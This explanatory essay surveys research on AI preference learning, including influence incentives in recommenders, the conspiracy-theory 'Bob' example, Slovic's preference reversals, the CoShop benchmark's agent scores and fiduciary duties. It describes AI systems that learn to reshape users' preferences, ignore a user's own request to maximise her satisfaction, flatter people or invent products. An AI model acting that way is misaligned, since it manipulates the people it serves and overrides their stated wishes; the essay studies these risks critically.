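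Evidence on misreading in practice includes experiments, cited by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which researchers induced people to stay off social media. Those people did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) used surveys and feed-design exercises with young American adults, and concluded that ranking news by the values people state could usefully complement ranking by engagement. However, some participants made choices for imagined readers, not for a feed they would use themselves.

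There is also evidence that learning from behaviour helps people. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, in which personalised rankings left shoppers substantially better off than a uniform bestseller list, although the gains were uneven. The same review cites Anwar and Hardt, who show that a recommender can exploit the gap between what tempts people and what is good for them. These findings are compatible, because a ranking learned from clicks can be much better for people than a bestseller list and still be worse than one based on what they would choose after some thought.

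Personal assistants have the same problem even when nobody is selling users' attention. Zhao and colleagues criticise assistants that repeat users' habits, and trace the fault to what Kleinberg and others have called the "inversion problem", in which software models a person's behaviour but not the state of mind behind it. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly argue that even a browser plug-in that works entirely for the user will push the content that holds her attention longest if it learns only from her activity.

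The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's actual preferences and the impulsive self as an obstacle to them. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that behaviour alone can't justify assumptions of this kind. The assumption seems right for someone who regrets an evening of scrolling, but less so for someone who always plans to read serious news, always ends up watching comedy, and is glad of it.

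### Changing: when wants are part of what the agent can alter

The user in this model wants the same things at the end of a session as at the start. Kleinberg and colleagues say that future work should also allow for people adapting to what they consume, for instance by forming habits. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a formal way to describe such changes, called a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

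- *S*, the possible states of the world.
- Θ, the possible states of the person's mind, including any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how she judges what happens.
- *A*, the actions open to the AI system.
- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), the probability that action *a* moves the world from *s* to *s*′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′; θ), the value that the person in state θ gives to that step.

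An assistance game also uses θ to describe what the human wants, but there θ stays fixed while the machine learns about it. In a DR-MDP, the agent's actions can change θ. For example, booking a seat with extra legroom changes the user's bank balance, and it may also change how she rates an ordinary seat on the next trip.

Once θ can move, the same action can get different ratings from the same person at different times, so a developer has to decide whose rating counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible answers. The most relevant one here is real-time reward, which scores each step by the person as she is at that step:

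total = sum over all steps *t* of *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; θₜ)

This is roughly what a company maximises when it trains a recommender on clicks over many steps, because each click comes from the user as she is at the time. A developer who added up the ratings a user gave an assistant after each trip would be measuring much the same thing. The total can also rise because the user has become someone who gives higher scores, even though the approach seems respectful in that nobody overrules what she wants now.

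Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who is worried about her health and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The developer trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training, soothing her worries produced more satisfaction than constantly encouraging her to eat well. The policy that maximises her satisfaction is therefore to ignore her first request and support her bad eating habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

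Preferences change even without AI, so measuring influence requires a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction baseline, which is how the person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, influences the person if it makes any other course of development more or less likely. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it influences the person.

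This definition doesn't require the system to gain from the change. Suppose that every best policy for finding cheap fares books flights at dawn, and that a year of dawn flights turns the user into an early riser. The objective then has an influence incentive, even though her new habits never helped the assistant find a fare. Some earlier definitions would call this a side effect. The wider definition catches changes that nobody planned, but finding an influence incentive doesn't establish a motive to manipulate.

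The definition also does not imply that influence is bad. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on DR-MDPs, holds that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. The traveller's baseline also involves influence, because without her assistant she would book on an airline's website, which is designed to shape what she buys. For a news feed, it is hard even to define what doing nothing would mean. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat it as showing the stories that other users voted for, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

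### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, Bob starts out with no interest in conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. If it shows him the content, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, but he goes back to having no interest if it then stops.

Bob's original self rates a step of conspiracy content at −100 and a step of inaction at 10. His altered self rates the content at 100 and inaction at −100. A system that always shows the content scores −100 on the first step, which the original Bob judges, and 100 on every later step. Its total over *H* steps is −100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100(*H* − 2), compared with 10*H* for doing nothing.

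| Number of steps | Always show the content | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Over three or more steps, the best policy under real-time reward is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. The original Bob would have rated three steps of this at −300. The example assumes that the system has Bob's exact ratings in both states, so it never misreads him. This is a problem for the value-learning view, because an agent with no remaining uncertainty about Bob could still change him in this way.

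Carroll and colleagues argue that the altered Bob's rating of 100 may not justify the unpleasant first step, even if he really does value the content that much. Adding up the ratings assumes that a point from one version of Bob is worth the same as a point from the other, which philosophers and economists dispute. They add an example that I find more persuasive. A person normally rates inaction at 5 and an influencing action at 0. After the influence, she rates inaction at 25 and the influencing action at 20. In both states she would rather the system left her alone. But over two steps, influencing her once and then doing nothing gives a total of 0 + 25 = 25, while leaving her alone throughout gives 5 + 5 = 10.

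Real-time reward thus favours an action that every version of the person opposes, because one version rates everything higher. Similarly, an assistant's cheerful messages could make a user give more generous star ratings, even if she disliked the messages and her flights were no better.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result, their Theorem 1. It covers a person with two possible sets of preferences, in a world with finitely many states where nothing happens by chance. She starts with one set, only a particular action in a particular situation can move her to the other, and she can never go back. Suppose that some policy earns more per step in the long run after the change than any policy can earn without it. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises real-time reward will change her. (The horizon is the number of future steps over which the system adds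 up its reward.)

The proof works because the system takes a loss once, when it makes the change, and gains at every step afterwards. Over enough steps, the gains will exceed any initial loss. Bob doesn't strictly meet the conditions, since he reverts when the content stops, but the arithmetic has the same form. Compared with doing nothing, the first step of conspiracy content loses 110 and each later step gains 90, so two later steps are enough to outweigh the loss. The theorem doesn't give the horizon needed in other cases. If changing someone lost 10,000 at first and then gained 1 per step, the system would have to look more than 10,000 steps ahead for the gains to exceed the loss.

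### Why a shorter horizon is no cure

Stopping the system from looking ahead is not a general remedy, even though influence pays off in the long run. If the developer had scored the system one step at a time, it would have left the original Bob alone, but such scoring can also reward clickbait. Readers click on a misleading headline, find little behind it, and lose trust in whatever the site recommends next.

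Suppose, for illustration, that a trusting reader is worth 3 per step when shown an ordinary story and 5 when shown clickbait, but only 1 per step after she has seen any clickbait. A system that looks one step ahead compares 5 with 3 and shows her clickbait. Over ten steps it scores 5 + 9 = 14, when ordinary stories would have scored 30. A system that looks two steps ahead and replans at each step keeps showing her ordinary stories, because losing her trust now would reduce the next step's value to 1. In this example, the short horizon creates the influence incentive. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

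A longer horizon can let a system find forms of influence that take many steps, such as slowly building a habit. It can also give the system more time to make up for any reward it gives up at first to influence someone. But it also makes the system count the reward that influence loses later, as with clickbait. A developer who lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait may therefore make it worthwhile for the system to foster addiction, and shortening the horizon to prevent that may bring the clickbait back.

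Some kinds of influence can be the best policy only at intermediate horizons. In one example the paper constructs, influence loses 10 on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, like a novelty wearing off, while inaction always earns 1. Influence is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a developer who tested the system at 5 and 20 steps would find nothing wrong.

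It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is optimising. Suppose a platform chooses each video separately, picking the one it predicts will lead to the longest total viewing session. That prediction depends on which videos come next, and the platform keeps retraining its prediction model on the results of its latest choices. Carroll and colleagues show that each round of retraining improves the policy in the same way as a standard method of long-horizon reinforcement learning. If the predictions are accurate enough and users' behaviour follows stable patterns, the system ends up with the policy that a long-horizon learner would have found. The same would apply to a flight assistant if its developer chose each suggestion by how likely the user was to keep her subscription for a year.

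Companies do optimise for the long run. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes experiments at Pinterest in which the recommender learned from users' later behaviour as well as their immediate reactions. The researchers measured results such as saves, total time spent and the number of people active each day, week and month. These measures can reveal the damage done by clickbait, because people who lose trust stop coming back, but they can't reveal a change like Bob's, which makes him come back more often.

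### What happened in simulations

Some of the same researchers tested the idea on simulated users before they had the general theory. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represented each user's taste as a direction, like a compass bearing, and made an item more valuable the closer it lay to that direction. The users' tastes began around 130 degrees. At each step, users chose from a slate of items and then shifted their tastes somewhat towards what they expected the recommender to offer, trading off future enjoyment against their current preferences. They were also designed to choose less randomly when their tastes were near 80 or 270 degrees. Because predictable users could give a recommender more engagement, it could increase engagement by moving users' tastes towards those directions.

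The study compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximised engagement at each step, with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise it over the whole interaction. It then scored the items users chose against three standards: their tastes at the time, their tastes at the start, and the tastes they would have developed with a recommender that picked at random. The random recommender served as a proxy for not intervening. The study also trained another reinforcement learning recommender on the sum of the three scores, which penalised it for shifting tastes in ways the second and third standards didn't support.

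| Standard | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Tastes at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes with a random recommender | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement and pushed users' tastes into one small region. The content they ended up consuming had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender pushed tastes in the same direction, but less strongly.

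The penalty worked, but partly by construction, since the researchers trained the recommender on the same scores they used to judge it. The drop in engagement is more informative. Carroll and colleagues call it slight, but a fall from 7.49 to 5.28 is about 30%, which a company would notice. Compared with the short-sighted recommender, the drop was only about 8%.

These scores required knowing the simulated users' true tastes, which no real company can know, so the researchers also trained a model to predict how tastes would change, using only the slates that users saw and the choices they made. The model overestimated the scores of the unpenalised long-horizon recommender. When that recommender had been trained on simulated interactions, its predicted total across the three standards was 7.17, while its true total was 3.36. The model still ranked it well below the penalised one. A company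 with a reasonable account of how its users choose could, in principle, use such a model to compare recommenders before releasing them.

The simulation is weak evidence that real recommenders behave this way. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which a reinforcement learning system would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and that not all real settings are like this. They based the simulated users' psychology on an economic theory of how people choose their own preferences, not on measurements of people using a recommender. The simulation does show that ordinary training can discover this kind of influence without anyone programming it in, where such influence is possible.

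### Does an incentive in a model make a trained system act on it?

A sceptic can accept the mathematics and still doubt that it matters. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that incentive analysis is descriptive, and that an incentive has no effect on an agent's behaviour if it never enters the agent's decision problem. A phone assistant, for example, may never have learned anything about how its choices affect its user's tastes. The theory also describes the best policies under an objective, and for most objectives developers don't train for long enough, or on good enough data, to find them.

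I think this objection is correct but limited, and it helps identify what must be true for the theory to apply to a real product.

A system can learn to change users' preferences only if its actions can affect those preferences and the changes show up during training. An assistant that writes persuasive messages and remembers months of conversation has more ways to alter someone's tastes than one that returns a plain list of fares. But if it is trained only on single bookings, or with simulated customers whose wants never change, it can't learn that changing someone's wants improves its metric. It might still influence people by accident.

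**A system learns to influence users only if its training is strong enough to detect the gain from doing so.** A small gain that arrives months later is hard to distinguish from other variation in people's behaviour. Recommenders also filter and reorder their results, for instance to add variety, and this may weaken any influence. Carroll and colleagues note that nobody has yet studied how much these features reduce a system's ability to influence people.

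A recommender can learn to influence users without any concept of their beliefs if its data contain a pattern in which people who saw certain content clicked more the following week. The company can also do the optimising instead of the agent. If it tries twenty versions of an assistant and keeps the one with the best retention after six months, it may select a version that makes users more dependent, even though no version was trained to do so. An analysis of the agent's own decision problem would miss this possibility, because the incentive affects the product through the company's decision.

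**The score must come from the person after the influence.** Converting Bob scores well because the altered Bob does the rating. If the developer had fixed the scoring rule using the original Bob's judgements, every step of conspiracy content would have carried a penalty of 100, and the best policy would have been to leave him alone. Clicks, star ratings and renewals usually come from people who have already spent time with the product, so a developer can easily meet this condition without intending to. It is also the easiest condition for a developer to check, by asking when the person gave each score and what the system had already done to her by then.

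It is unclear how often deployed products meet all three conditions. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured how much recommenders undesirably influence preferences in practice, and the 2024 paper leaves open whether real recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies. It does list clickbait, and flattery by language models trained on human feedback, as documented behaviour that fits the theory. However, clickbait can arise from one-step optimisation, so it is not evidence that a deployed system has learned to reshape preferences over months.

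For the flight assistant, the theory is most useful for deciding where to look for problems. An assistant that learns from one booking at a time and shows a plain list of fares gives little cause for concern. There is much more reason to check one that talks to the same person for a year while its developer chooses between versions by how many users renew. Similar travellers who booked for themselves over the same year could serve as a rough inaction baseline.

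## The view that people form their preferences with the agent's help

On the construction view, many users have less definite preferences than Bob, who had a firm rating of conspiracy content before the recommender changed him, or the human in an assistance game, who has a fixed θ that the machine can learn. Someone who has never heard that some fares forbid changes can't know what a changeable fare is worth to her. However an agent words the question, she can only guess or say she doesn't know. She needs to see what the fares allow, or have someone explain the difference, and she forms her preference as she learns this.

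The usual vocabulary does not easily describe a person who forms her preferences with the agent's help. A survey of the field, *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), sorts preferences into explicit and implicit ones, both of which exist before the agent looks for them.

### The evidence from psychology

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic argues that two decades of research on decisions best fits the view that people form their preferences as they make choices. He opens with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, like a person who reads her own preferences with some error. The second calls them as they are, like a person who knows her preferences as surely as the multiplication table. The third, who represents the view Slovic favors, says that pitches are nothing until he calls them.

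Much of that research grew out of a gambling experiment. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic gave 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The risky bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Each student picked the bet in each pair that he would rather play. After about an hour of other work, he imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price he would sell it for.

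A student with a settled ranking should put the higher price on the bet he chose. But 127 of the 173 (73%) put the higher price on the risky bet every time they had chosen the safe one. They described their preferences as just as strong in these cases as in others, so they weren't indifferent. Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough for the poor odds, whereas people choosing between two bets have no such starting point.

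The result held up when Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where players staked their own money. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972) reports that when players had chosen the safe bet, they priced the risky one higher 81% of the time. Slovic recounts how two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, set out to discredit the finding but reproduced it. The pattern also appears outside gambling. In another study Slovic describes, 74% of people chose $1,600 in 18 months over $2,500 in five years, but 75% put a higher price on the later payment.

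An assistant could run into the same problem with flights. To find out how much a user values a nonstop flight, it could ask how much extra she would pay for one, or show her two flights and let her pick. The experiments suggest that she may rank the flights differently depending on the method, because naming a price draws attention to money.

The reversals don't settle whether preferences exist before anyone asks. A defender of value learning could say that she had a preference all along and that pricing distorts it. The agent would then need to know which answer is distorted, and Slovic points out that calling a bet "overpriced" does not make the choice the true preference. This is the same problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raise. Still, the reversals show that an agent shouldn't treat one answer to one form of question as the user's ranking.

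Slovic also cites two studies in which the reversals disappeared in experimental markets where people faced repeated decisions, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A consultant who flies twice a month and pays for her own mistakes is in a somewhat similar position, so the construction view probably describes her less well than it describes a first-time buyer.

People also forget to mention things they care about. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, found that people listing their objectives for an important decision left out nearly half of the ones they later recognized as relevant, and considered the missing objectives almost as important as those they had listed. These people may have had the objectives all along and needed only a reminder, so the finding is better evidence against relying on an open-ended question than for the view that people construct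 their preferences when asked. Either way, an agent that books from the user's first list will miss much of what the user cares about.

### CoPref: what a user needs before she can answer

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) turns the construction view into a model called CoPref, short for "co-constructed preferences". A product has a set of features *F*, such as price, size and material. The user's preference state at turn *t*, *S*ₜ, is the subset of those features on which she has formed a preference. Most tests of AI agents assume an expert user, who has a preference on every feature from the start (*S*ₜ = *F*) and can therefore answer any question. A CoPref user starts with only a few features in *S*₁.

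The requirements for adding a feature depend on its type. The types come from economists' work in the 1970s on what buyers must know to judge a product.

| Type of feature | What the user needs first | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Search, such as price or size | Nothing, because she already knows | Ask a question (an example or explanation also works) |
| Experience, such as how a style looks | To see real options | Show examples |
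| Credence, such as viscose or lyocell fabric | Technical knowledge | Explain the feature |

After each message from the agent, the model checks which features the message refers to and how. If the agent asks about a search feature, the model adds it to the user's preference state. If the agent asks about a credence feature, the state doesn't change, because the user has no answer. At the end, the user judges the agent's recommendations using only the features in her final state, so she can pass over the best product on the list because she never learned what makes it better.

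Saracay and colleagues checked these assumptions with 25 people who imagined buying a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could answer a question, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature. Participants went on to state a preference for 85% of the features they requested examples of and 75% of the features they asked to have explained. Gender was the only feature that fell into the same type for everyone, so an agent can't work from a fixed list of what needs explaining.

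The study supports the claim that a question alone is often not enough. It is weaker evidence that people constructed preferences, because any written answer counted as a preference. Participants didn't have to spend money or live with the sweater, and nobody asked them again later.

### A first winter coat

Suppose a traveller from Miami who has never owned a winter coat is going to Chicago in January. She tells her assistant that she wants a medium coat for under $250, so her preference state contains size and price. The assistant asks what length she wants and whether she prefers down or synthetic filling. The questions are clear, but her answer, "I don't know, just something warm," adds nothing to her preference state.

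The assistant then shows her two coats with the same price, colour and filling, one ending at the waist and the other at the knee. "The long one," she says. "I'm walking from the station, and my legs would freeze in the other." Length was an experience feature for her, one she couldn't have named as a requirement but recognised as soon as she saw the contrast. Because the coats differed only in length, the assistant knows what she was reacting to. If the long coat had been blue and the short one brown, she might have been choosing by colour.

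Filling is a credence feature for her, and photographs won't help because down and synthetic filling can look the same. The assistant explains that down is lighter and packs smaller for the same warmth but insulates poorly when soaked, while synthetic filling is bulkier but copes better with damp. She chooses down because she has only a carry-on bag and the forecast is dry. Her state now contains size, price, length and filling, so the assistant can search for a coat she will recognise as right. For someone who grew up in Chicago, all four might have been search features, and asking about them in one message would have been quicker.

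### How agents did on CoShop

Saracay and colleagues built the CoShop benchmark to test whether AI agents can help people form their preferences. It uses catalogues of 26,000 to 40,000 products and 300 simulated users, 100 each for clothing, films and books. Each simulated user stands in for a real customer, and the target is an item that customer bought or rated highly. A language model writes each user's messages with access only to the features in that user's current preference state.

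The agent gets up to five turns of conversation, in which it can ask up to 20 questions and show up to 10 products. It then searches the catalogue and writes a report recommending five products, and the user picks one. The main score, team accuracy, is how often the user picks the target.

| Model | Clothing | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
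| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

Newer models have since replaced the strongest of these, so the pattern of failure is more informative than the scores, which are a poor guide to what the best agents can do now. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94% when it received the user's complete preferences at the start, so it had little trouble searching. Its average fell to 51% when it had to learn the preferences through conversation but could get any of them by asking, and to 28% with CoPref users. Nearly two thirds of the loss therefore came from having to talk to the user, and the rest came from preferences it couldn't learn by asking. The second drop wasn't universal, since two of the five models did slightly or somewhat better on films with CoPref users.

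Agents often asked questions when they should have been teaching users. A typical clothing shopper had preferences on about 37 features, but only six were search features, so questions alone could cover at most about a sixth of them. One in five of GPT-5.2's questions asked the user to confirm something she had already said. It also ended 37% of its conversations after two turns and started searching with much still unsettled. In 47% of its conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 described products that weren't in the catalogue. When users asked for more detail about a product, some agents only repeated features the users already knew about.

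Saracay and colleagues then tried two remedies on GPT-4.1 mini and gpt-oss-120b. Giving the agents each user's purchase or rating history, the kind of data an agent would use to infer preferences from behaviour, lowered team accuracy in all three catalogues. Replacing the agents' product descriptions during the conversation with complete lists of features worked much better, raising GPT-4.1 mini's average from 36% to 46%. In a separate test, simulated users who had both complete descriptions and complete preferences picked the target more often than the agent ranked it first.

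Some of the failures may come from the design of the benchmark. No model unlocked any credence features, but the software that checks the agents' messages counts an explanation only if it spends at least a paragraph on one feature, and the agents had instructions to keep messages brief. The method for sorting features is also crude. It compares each customer's past purchases with the catalogue and treats values she rarely chose as credence features. As a result, all 100 simulated readers needed a technical explanation before they could form a preference about a book's author.

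A deeper limitation is that every CoShop user has a hidden target from the start. The agent's examples and explanations can help her discover her preferences but can't change them. This makes CoPref closer to value learning than its name suggests, though the user has to discover θ along with the machine. It also means that CoShop can't detect steering. If an agent talked a real first-time buyer into a different coat and she was happy with it, there would be no hidden target to show what had happened.

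### Constructive Alignment: keeping track of how preferences move

*Constructive Alignment* deals with the case that CoShop leaves out, in which the conversation changes what the user wants. Its premises are that preferences come in layers, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to values, that they change over time, and that they form partly through interaction, including being asked about them. It concludes that designers should measure how a system changes people's preferences and limit those changes.

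The model extends the DR-MDP framework of Carroll and colleagues by tracking the user's beliefs separately from her preferences and by distinguishing what the agent does from how it presents options. Recommending a coat is an action, while the number and order of coats on the screen are part of the presentation. Designers and institutions can govern the presentation even when they don't control each recommendation.

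The system then tries to improve the user's well-being within five limits:

- **Inner coherence.** It shouldn't set the layers of her preferences against each other, for example by feeding a taste for upgrades when she is saving for a house.
- **Reflective endorsement.** Looking back at the end, she shouldn't reject the path she took.
- **Bounded influence.** Her preferences shouldn't move too far from where they would have been under a baseline policy.
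- **Epistemic integrity.** Factual errors that affect her preferences shouldn't grow.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

These limits have to be applied together. The altered Bob might well endorse his own conversion, so reflective endorsement alone would permit it. Bounded influence or epistemic integrity would have to rule it out.

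Bounded influence is the most fully specified of the five. At each time *t*, it takes the user's expected preferences under the system's policy π and under the baseline policy π₀, and measures the distance between them:

Δ(*t*) = *d*(E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀])

The distance must never exceed a maximum δ, and the sum of the distances over the whole period must not exceed a budget *B*. Suppose θ is a single number for how much a traveller cares about comfort, δ is 1 and *B* is 10. An assistant that permanently raises θ by 0.5 uses up the budget in 20 trips. One that raises it by 0.9 for five trips, after which it falls back, uses 4.5. The rule therefore restricts lasting changes more heavily than brief ones, even when the lasting changes come from learning something true. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that the baseline in education could be a human tutor, and a competent shop assistant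 might be the baseline for buying coats.

The formula also has a gap because it compares only averages. If an assistant were equally likely to push her taste for comfort up or down by 5, her expected preference would not change and the assistant would pass both tests. A usable version would have to compare the whole range of outcomes.

*Constructive Alignment* tells developers what to look for, but it reports no experiments and leaves the measures, the tolerances and the baseline to later work. It acknowledges that a no-intervention baseline is a poor guide when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Its most practical suggestion is that requirements should grow with a system's influence, so that an assistant that serves the same user for years has to meet a higher standard than a fare search.

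### The objection that whoever picks the examples steers the result

The assistant in Miami chose which two coats to show. If it had shown two knee-length coats, one with a fur-trimmed hood for $240 and one without for $180, the traveller might have formed a preference about hoods and never thought about length. If it had explained only how well down packs, she would have chosen down for the wet spring trip too. It could have done either without saying anything false. An agent that helps people form preferences has more power over them than one that only asks what they prefer, and a company that earns more from some coats than from others has a reason to use that power.

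Users who are unsure what they want may need an agent's help most and also be the easiest to steer. *Constructive Alignment* reviews research indicating that making a choice changes people's preferences most often when those preferences were weak or uncertain beforehand.

A defender of the construction view can reply that an agent also steers the traveller by staying silent, because it leaves her to the influence of the shop's website, just as booking alone leaves her to the airline's. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* makes the similar point that people deciding on the spot use whatever cues are available, including misleading ones. This is a good reason to prefer a helpful agent to an unhelpful one, but it doesn't make the agent's selection fair. Three safeguards might make it fair.

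**Balanced contrasts** would show options that differ in one respect and give the advantages of each. CoShop supports this indirectly, because complete product descriptions helped users find their targets. But a complete description can still be unbalanced, and a list of 77 features would overwhelm a real shopper. Agents were told to act as impartial and honest advisers when writing their reports, but the benchmark didn't measure whether they did.

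An agent may be able to prompt people while supplying less of the content itself. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, tested several ways of helping people list what mattered to them. People listed more objectives, with no loss of quality, when they were given category names or when they were warned that important objectives were missing and challenged to do better. Sample objectives helped less. An assistant could therefore ask, "Is there anything about comfort or the weather?" before it shows a coat. The user would then supply the content, though the assistant would still choose the categories. The experiment measured the number and quality of objectives, so it doesn't show whether category names steer people less than examples do.

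If the assistant explains down and synthetic filling before recommending a coat, the user can form a view of them before she knows which coat it will recommend. The sweater study tested part of this and found that most people who received an explanation could then state a preference. It didn't compare explanations given before and after a recommendation, or test how far slanted explanations moved people. CoShop adds little evidence because its agents hardly explained anything.

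**Letting the user reopen the choice** has some support from research outside AI. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted as they made a decision and then returned to where they had been. The shift was gone after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. If the same holds for purchases made with an assistant, a traveller who can cancel her order the next day will judge the coat with much less influence from the conversation. In that case, the assistant should also be slow to save "prefers down" to her profile after a single purchase. CoPref assumes that preferences never fade once formed, so CoShop can't test this safeguard.

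Asking the same question again may not be enough. In a smaller experiment in their 1971 paper, Lichtenstein and Slovic had 14 students play for real money, reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider before giving a final one. When the students had chosen the safe bet, they still priced the risky one higher 56% of the time. An assistant that revisits a choice should therefore ask about it in a different way. If the traveller first picked the long coat from a pair of photographs, the assistant could ask her the next day how much extra she would pay for the length, and hold the order if the two answers conflict.

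## The view that an agent owes loyalty, not a match to preferences

An assistant that helps a traveller decide which coat she wants is also well placed to sell her a particular one. The loyalty view starts from that power and compares the assistant to a lawyer or trustee, who has to meet the standards of a role because clients cannot check every decision. The view has a philosophical version, about what an assistant should aim at, and a legal one, about what the companies behind it owe the user.

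### The argument from roles

Most research on making AI serve people aims to satisfy their preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) breaks this approach into four theses and argues against each. Micah Carroll also led the work on changing preferences that includes the Bob example. The paper is a broad review rather than a decisive refutation, and its arguments vary in how much they matter for assistants.

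One thesis is that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, which a reward or utility function can represent as numbers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that the noisy-choice model allows only for random slips, whereas people's mistakes follow patterns. They propose that an AI system should assume people use their limited time and attention sensibly. Such a system would learn more from a flight the traveller picked after an hour of comparison than from one she picked quickly in a taxi. They suggest that this assumption may avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann found with preferring simple explanations, though her bookings alone cannot confirm that it is correct.

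Scoring options with numbers also means having to rank every pair or treat them as equal. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy where she faces poverty and moving to a richer country without political freedom. She may prefer neither, yet not find them equal. If she did, an extra $100 in one country would decide her choice, and it probably wouldn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, and no single number for each country can represent it.

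Their deeper objection is that a bare ranking of options leaves out the reasons for it. In their model, a person evaluates the options by each value she cares about, weighs those values against each other where she can, and then chooses. In the example of the late-night flights home, an agent that doesn't know whether the traveller was saving money or hurrying back to her children can't tell what to book when the children are away at camp.

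Another thesis is that rational agents maximise expected utility, so designers should build AI systems that do the same. Its defenders argue that anyone who does otherwise is open to exploitation. Suppose a woman has no ranking between a beach holiday and a mountain holiday. She swaps the mountain holiday for the beach one, then pays a $50 fee to swap back, and has lost $50 for nothing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, following the philosopher Elliott Thornley, reply that she can protect herself by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. Since she has already turned down the mountain holiday without a fee, she would refuse to pay $50 to get it back. A person can therefore have gaps in her ranking and still be rational.

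An assistant that maximises its total score across all tasks has a reason to influence which tasks it gets. Suppose it scores 10 for a completed flight booking and 4 for a completed insurance claim. If it talks the user out of the claim and into a weekend away, it gains 6. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest an agent that ranks outcomes within each task but doesn't rank one series of tasks against another, so it has no steady reason to push the user towards either. They say it is unclear how to build such an agent at scale.

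Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the thesis most relevant to personal assistants, that serving one person means satisfying her preferences as fully as possible. They argue that preferences change and depend on other people. An agent can handle some changes by aiming at what the user would want if she knew more. But tastes also drift, people deliberately take up new ways of life, and people in harsh conditions learn to want what they can get. In these cases the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, so the agent can't decide which to serve from preferences alone.

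They conclude that an assistant should aim to be a good assistant. In their sketch, a good assistant remembers how little it may know about the person. When options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice and doesn't pretend to know which is best. It respects the values behind her requests, even when they conflict with what she asks for, and lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also considers other people's interests and may refuse to harm them on her behalf.

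The remaining thesis is that an AI system serving many people should maximise the sum of their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that comparing one person's gains with another's needs a moral justification that utility theory doesn't supply, that the calculation would be intractable, and that no developer has an incentive to do it impartially. They propose that the people affected negotiate norms for each kind of system, so a developer would not be free to define the assistant's role alone.

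They accept, however, that a single score can work for a narrow task in which people readily trade one value for another, and they give travel planning as an example. By their account, preference matching is a reasonable way to choose the Chicago flight. Their case against it is stronger for an assistant that also reads the traveller's email and plans her weekends for years.

### Duties of loyalty and care

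In agency law, an agent is a fiduciary, someone who must act for the benefit of the principal, the person who gives the instructions. The law firm ZwillGen describes two of the agent's duties. The duty of care requires competence, diligence and prudence, and the duty of loyalty requires putting the client first and managing conflicts of interest. A travel agent would breach the duty of care by carelessly booking a flight to the wrong airport, and the duty of loyalty by choosing an airline because it pays the agent a commission.

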